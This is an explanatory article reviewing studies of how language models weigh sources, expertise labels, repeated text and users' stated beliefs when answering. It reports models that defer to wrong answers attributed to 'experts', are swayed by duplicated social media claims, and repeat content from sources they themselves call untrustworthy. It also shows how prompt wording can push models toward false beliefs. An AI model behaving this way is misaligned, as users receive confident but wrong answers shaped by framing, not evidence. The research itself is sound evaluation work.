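Users' stated beliefs also affect the answers. In Koopman and Zuccon's tests, models generally accepted the most myths when the user wrote "I truly believe" before the statement, and the fewest when the user claimed to be very skeptical. The researchers then had each model write a passage for or against a myth and included it in the next prompt. No model accepted more than 8% of the myths when the passages argued against them. When the passages argued in favor, Llama 3.3 accepted 65%, Gemini 51% and GPT-4o 41%, but Llama 4 only 4%. Most of these models could therefore write passages for either side that then influenced their own answers.

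None of these studies asked the same question in both everyday and technical words, or told the model how educated the user was. A direct test could ask a chatbot "are seed oils bad for you" and "does dietary linoleic acid raise markers of inflammation", and compare both answers with the same systematic review. The theory of the training loss predicts a better answer to the technical version. But that prediction applies most clearly to base models, and tuning may have taught a chatbot to answer both versions in much the same way.

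Educated users may get better answers simply because they already know the expert view and so ask fewer questions with false assumptions. A teacher who knows that learning styles are a myth won't ask for lessons tailored to them, and a doctor is unlikely to ask how magnets treat arthritis. Users who hold false beliefs may therefore be the least likely to have them corrected.

### Tracing an answer to documents

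When a model repeats a myth, researchers can look for documents it might have learned the myth from. Jia and colleagues used What's In My Big Data?, a text-matching tool that finds the documents in an open corpus that contain given words or phrases. Most of the Dolma documents that supported the disputed medical claims came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. Very few came from research papers, clinicians' forums or medical encyclopedias. For the medical abbreviations, research papers were the largest source, with a median share of 46% in one test set and 33% in another.

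The prominence of blogs is partly expected, since they made up almost a quarter of the web text in the audit by Wettig and colleagues. Jia and colleagues classified only the sources that supported the disputed claims, so it is unclear whether the rebuttals came from specialists or mostly from other bloggers and journalists.

A matching document doesn't prove that the model learned the claim from it. The model might have learned it from a paraphrase that the search missed, from examples used in tuning, or from several documents that imply the claim without stating it. Jia and colleagues found that Alpaca's accuracy on abbreviations correlated less with counts in RedPajama (0.56), an open imitation of the corpus behind Alpaca's base model, than with counts in two other corpora (0.64). Different corpora draw on much of the same web, so a count can predict a model's answers even if the model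 wasn't trained on the documents counted.

Influence functions are a more direct way to look for causes. They estimate how much more probable an answer would become if one training document had counted slightly more in training. The estimate is

influence = gₐᵀ H⁻¹ g_d

where gₐ and g_d are the gradients of the loss on the answer and on the document, meaning lists of how fast each loss changes as each of the model's parameters changes. H describes how the gradient of the total training loss itself changes with the parameters. The influence is positive if learning to predict the document also makes the answer more probable, even if the two share no words.

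H is far too large to compute in full for a model with billions of parameters, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also describes the effect of a small change to one document's weight, and may be inaccurate when thousands of documents are removed at once. Jia and colleagues suggest influence functions as a next step, but their evidence comes only from text matching. The surest test is to remove the documents, retrain the model and see whether its answer changes, but retraining a large model is very expensive.

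### Frequency, tuning or reasoning

A test that records only a chatbot's answer can't show why the chatbot gave it. If a chatbot correctly answers that teaching to students' learning styles doesn't help them, its training text may have contained more rebuttals of the idea than endorsements. Its developers may have tuned it on similar questions or rewarded it for correcting misconceptions. Or it may have inferred the answer from other things it learned about memory and teaching.

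Comparing a base model with its tuned version isolates the effect of tuning better, but the comparison is still imperfect. A base model hasn't been tuned to answer questions, so its score depends heavily on the prompt. Chatbots also now write part of the web, so a base model's training text may include answers from earlier tuned models, and it could learn to correct myths by imitating them.

Reasoning is just as hard to isolate. Calderon and colleagues found that it also helps models recall facts they have already stored, so a model that answers better after writing out its steps may have either drawn a conclusion from evidence or recalled one. For example, a model that answers a question about learning styles correctly after reasoning may only have remembered a rebuttal.

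Researchers could study models whose training text is public, counting assertions and rebuttals for several hundred claims instead of 12 and testing the base and tuned versions with and without reasoning. Claims with many rebuttals would still differ from the others in plausibility and in how much they matter to people, so researchers would have to vary the rebuttals and train the model further to isolate their effect. Koopman and Zuccon suggest the open model OLMo 2 for such an experiment.

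## Tests with labelled and repeated sources in the prompt

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, which puts passages from several pages into the prompt, and these passages may disagree. Researchers imitate this by giving a model conflicting statements, each with a named source, and asking a question that the statements answer differently. If swapping only the names changes the model's answer, the names influenced it.

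These tests measure how a trained model responds to signs of expertise in the prompt, not how much it learned from experts in training. A model could learn equally from a blog and a journal and still favor the journal's claim when the prompt names both.

### Source types and repetition

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert used invented facts and sources, so that neither a model's knowledge nor a real newspaper's reputation could affect the result. They took fictional people, buildings and events and changed one detail of each, such as a nationality or a budget, which gave 7,440 pairs of equally plausible descriptions. They gave the models each pair as two plain tables and had them choose between the two values. The sources were government agencies, newspapers, named people and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505.

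Preference here means the change in an answer's probability when the prompt names sources. Suppose a model gives an answer a 50% probability when the prompt names no sources, and 60% when a newspaper supports that answer and a social media user supports the alternative. The model's preference for the newspaper is then 10 percentage points.

All 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, preferred information with a source to information without one. Eleven preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual, and governments ranked first overall, followed by newspapers. The models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. An academic title, the label closest to expertise in these tests, had only a weak effect. The prompts gave no way to tell which value was right, but most models seldom chose "Can't be answered" when the researchers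 added that option.

The researchers then repeated the social media claim and left the government claim as it was.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points |
| The same table twice from one user | 30.0 points |
| One table with two users named above it | 6.2 points |

In the first two cases, all 13 models switched to preferring the social media claim. In the third, they still preferred the government's claim. Repeating the text therefore swayed the models much more than adding a second supporter did, even when the repeat came from the same user. A chatbot that retrieves several copies of one newspaper column could likewise give the column too much weight.

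Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore retrained one small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. They kept an unchanged copy as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one table appeared twice. The student's loss was

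0.2 × D(teacher, student; no repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. The first term preserves the model's original preferences. The second trains the student to answer a repetitive prompt as the teacher answers the same prompt without the repetition.

This training and a prompt about credibility together reduced the effect of repetition from 45.9 to 9.6 points when a government claim competed with an unattributed one, and from 33.2 to 7.2 points when it competed with a social media claim. The preference for governments over unattributed claims fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, while the preference for governments over social media users rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points. Before training, the preference for governments over social media users was about a tenth as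 large as the effect of a second copy.

The training examples had used only newspapers and named people, so the remedy carried over to new kinds of source. Whether it works on ordinary prose or in larger models is unknown. The remedy also keeps the model's existing ranking, good or bad. Two independent witnesses should count for more than one, but a model trained to discount a second copy might wrongly discount a second witness.

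### The word "expert"

A government agency has authority but may not be an expert in the subject of a question. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models how a group of friends, experts or other language models had supposedly answered a yes-or-no question. The group was always unanimous and was right half the time, so its answer gave no information about which answer was correct.

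When the group was wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer to 36.5% of reading-comprehension questions if the group was nine experts, and to 16.0% if it was nine language models. On multi-step reasoning questions, the figures were 39.0% and 15.5%. Groups of friends had about as much influence as groups of language models. These figures include mistakes the models would have made anyway, since they got 4% to 12% of the questions wrong when they weren't shown a group's answers.

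In a second experiment, one person and one language model disagreed. The tested models rarely changed their answers. If the person was an expert, the changed answers moved to the expert's side in over 90% of cases on the same two kinds of question. If the person was a friend, they moved to the other language model's side about 60% of the time.

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, excluded ordinary mistakes by counting only questions that a model had first answered correctly. They added one sentence favoring a particular wrong option. The models switched to that option 41.1% of the time when the sentence attributed the choice to "a subject expert", compared with 12.5% when it attributed the choice to most people who had seen the question. In other versions, the sentence gave the source's accuracy as a percentage.

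| Model | Expert | Source right 90% of the time | Source right 50% | Source right 20% | Most people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 58.6% | 8.8% | 1.3% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 20.3% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.0% | 25.9% | 28.2% | 27.3% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.6% | 7.0% | 7.4% | 9.1% |

In every model, the word "expert" had more effect than a stated accuracy of 90%, though the margins of error overlap for all but Claude. Qwen followed a source that was right 20% of the time as readily as one that was right 90%. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them easier to sway.

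Deferring to the expert could be reasonable, because the models got only about half of the questions right on their own. Their accuracy was 84.9% when the expert chose the right option and 30.0% when the expert chose a wrong one, compared with 49.9% after an irrelevant sentence of similar length. On these figures, including the expert's choice in the prompt would improve a model's overall accuracy if the expert were right more than about 36% of the time.

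But a model that recognised good judgment would follow an expert mainly when the expert was right. These models chose the expert's option 84.9% of the time when it was right and 52.4% of the time when it was wrong, a difference of about 33 points. For "most people", the figures were 73.8% and 25.6%, a difference of about 48 points. The label "expert" made the models choose an answer more often, but with less regard to whether it was correct.

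### Ranks, writing style and a dog

Deference can also increase with rank. In Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, the researchers gave 11 open models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, with a sentence about which answer somebody favored. They varied that person's seniority. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54.3% of one set of medical questions right unaided, and the endorsements changed this as follows:

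| Who endorsed the answer | Wrong answer endorsed | Right answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −1.9 points | −12.7 points |
| Third-year medical student | −3.3 points | −4.9 points |
| Chief medical resident | −9.3 points | +11.6 points |
| Board-certified physician | −35.6 points | +38.1 points |

The first-year student's support for the right answer lowered accuracy more than support for a wrong one, which suggests that a beginner's endorsement counted against an answer. Results for other models were less clear. On the same questions, Qwen 2.5 scored 18 points higher after the first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, perhaps because any extra sentence changed how it responded.

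Mammen and colleagues also looked for a connection between titles and writing style. They prepared correct answers in the style of a senior expert and in the style of a beginner, without saying who was speaking, and calculated the average difference between the model's internal states for the two. When they subtracted this difference from the model's internal state during a test, a physician's wrong endorsement misled the model less. Because the difference came from style alone, models may process expert prose and expert titles in a similar way. A wellness company that writes like a doctor might therefore gain some of the influence that a doctor's title has on models. The evidence for this would be weaker if subtracting an unrelated direction in the model's internal states had much the same effect.

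Sources with no expertise can sway small models. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, told three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a given option was the answer to a question. On average, such a hint multiplied the odds of that option by a roughly constant factor, unless the model was already nearly certain about it. The professor had the largest effect, and the friend and the dog had almost equal effects.

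With four options, we can calculate how much a hint should matter. If a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, its choice should multiply the odds of that option by

3r / (1 − r)

The factor is 27 for a source that is right 90% of the time and 0 for a source that is never right. It is 1 for a source that is right 25% of the time, so the model should ignore that source. Yet when Guo and colleagues described a source as right 25% of the time or never, Qwen and Gemma still moved substantially towards its choice. They moved away from an option when they were told explicitly in the hint that it was not the answer, so they could use negative information in that form.

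Models tend to give a claim somewhat less weight when it is presented as hearsay, even if no source is named. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a new piece of information about a scene, introduced either as something "you learned" or as something that someone had said. The information usually moved the models' probabilities in the expected direction, by 16 to 29 points on average across 15 setups that included recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Hearsay moved them 2 to 9 points less in 13 of the setups. The data can't show how much less weight hearsay should get.

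Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, compared 19 ways of stating a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. Citing an authority and writing formally were among the most persuasive ways. "My brother believes" was among the least. Talking to the model as if it were a small child also worked well, so persuasive wording isn't always a sign of expertise. Larger models and models tuned as assistants went along with the false beliefs less often.

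### Recognising a better source without using it

A model may repeat claims from the worse source even when it can identify the better one. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of encyclopedias, newspapers, forums, fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy texts. They labelled each document with its supposed source and told the tested models to disregard untrustworthy sources. The error rates below are for different combinations of sources.

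| Error | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered from a single untrustworthy document | 99–100% | 99–100% | 37–71% |
| Failed to give the better source's answer when two conflicted | 10–34% | 1–28% | 3–29% |
| Included the worse source's claim in a summary | 20–79% | 41–87% | 5–67% |

No model consistently trusted the better source. Models that reason before answering, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did best when two documents contradicted each other, because they could compare the two. They did much worse when no other document contradicted the unreliable one. This is worrying for obscure subjects, where a search may find only one page.

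All the models could identify the better sources when asked. In one test, Gemini's reasoning included a warning that fan fiction is not a factual source, yet its summary named a grant program that appeared only in the fan fiction. Newer models may make fewer of these errors, since reasoning already helped in 2025.

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a news site had given a different number and asked again. The 132 sites were real and varied in reliability and popularity. The size of a model's change barely correlated with the site's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07). When the researchers compared two sites of different reliability, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable one only slightly more often than chance, 51% to 52% of the time.

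The researchers also had the models rate each site's reliability before answering again. These ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the reference scores, so they were somewhat accurate but wrong for many sites. The changes in the models' answers then had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings and 0.09 with actual reliability, so the models also did not fully act on their own ratings. Larger and newer models were better at accepting claims that brought their answers closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing between sources.

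Writing the judgment down before answering seems to help models, and writing down other kinds of evidence may help too. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models 64 coin tosses either one by one or as a summary of the totals. Most models gave the two forms different weight. When three of them reasoned first and wrote out the counts, they treated both forms as worth close to 64 tosses.

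### Why the results conflict

Schuster and colleagues found clear preferences between sources, while Ashkinaze and colleagues found almost none. The second group compared only news sites, which differ less from one another than a government agency differs from a social media user. That may not fully explain the different results, because Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) found strong preferences among real news outlets in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*. They gave 12 models pairs of articles with the same content under different outlets' names, and asked which article had higher journalistic standards. The larger models often favored particular outlets and ranked the outlets similarly.

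Differences in the task are a more likely explanation. Khan's models had to compare two sources and judge quality, so the label was an obvious thing to use. Schuster's were also given two sources together, and the facts were invented, so the models had no answer of their own. Ashkinaze's were given one source at a time and already had an answer. A model's ranking of sources may affect its answers only when a prompt puts two of them together. Researchers could test this by presenting Ashkinaze's claims in pairs.

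The two groups' findings agree on popularity. Schuster's models preferred larger newspapers, and Ashkinaze's responded slightly more to popular sites than to reliable ones. Models may learn popularity more easily than reliability from a corpus because people mention popular sources more often.

The effect of a source label also depends on the subject of the claim. When Khan's models chose between papers with different journal labels, they chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. This is closer to recognising expertise than applying a fixed ranking of journals. A test that gives each source a single reliability score would not detect this difference. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), which compares spiritual and scientific testimony, likewise reports that the effect of a source label can reverse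 depending on the content of the statement.

The two studies also appear to conflict over majorities, but only Schuster and colleagues tested putting the same text in the prompt twice. This had a large effect, and models preferred repeated social media claims to those of a government agency. Telling a model that others agreed had a fairly small effect in both studies. Schuster and colleagues found little effect when they named two users above a single table. Ravikiran and Vohra reported the majority view in a single sentence, and "most people" had much less influence than an expert.

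These tests don't show where the preferences came from. Khan and colleagues counted how often ten training corpora mention each outlet together with the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News had high counts but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but ranked high. This mismatch rules out the simplest frequency explanation. But as with the disputed medical claims, a simple count mixes praise with criticism, so models could still have learned the ranking from the opinions people express about each outlet. Post-training also affects the preferences, since two models built on the same version of Llama had markedly different ones.

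### Asking for an expert's answer

A user who wants the specialists' view could ask a chatbot to answer as a cardiologist, or ask it what cardiologists conclude. The first request cues the model to imitate a kind of writer, while the second asks for a fact about specialists, which a model can learn from a good newspaper as well as from a journal. The theory of the training loss predicts that either could help if the model has learned what specialists think.

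There is little direct evidence that expert roles help. Mammen and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which giving models an expert role made them rely less on shortcuts and correct themselves more. Jhang cites another study in which assigned roles had only a limited effect on models' probability estimates. Neither result shows that an expert role brings answers closer to specialists' conclusions. A model could adopt a cardiologist's vocabulary and still give a popular but wrong answer, and the vocabulary would make the mistake harder for a reader to spot.

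Specific instructions have often worked better than general ones. In tests by Richter and colleagues, asking models to correct unsupported assumptions worked much better than asking for scientific evidence. Khan and colleagues found that telling models not to favor any news source did little, whereas Ashkinaze improved the results by asking models to rate each source before answering. Asking a model "what have systematic reviews found, and where do specialists disagree?" may therefore do more than telling it to "answer as an expert".

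In a direct test, researchers would ask a model the same questions plainly, with an expert role, and as questions about what specialists conclude, then score all the answers against recent systematic reviews. Some questions should be on topics where the evidence is weak. If asked what specialists conclude about full-fat dairy, a model can answer that the evidence is insufficient, but it might give a confident recommendation if told to answer as a cardiologist.
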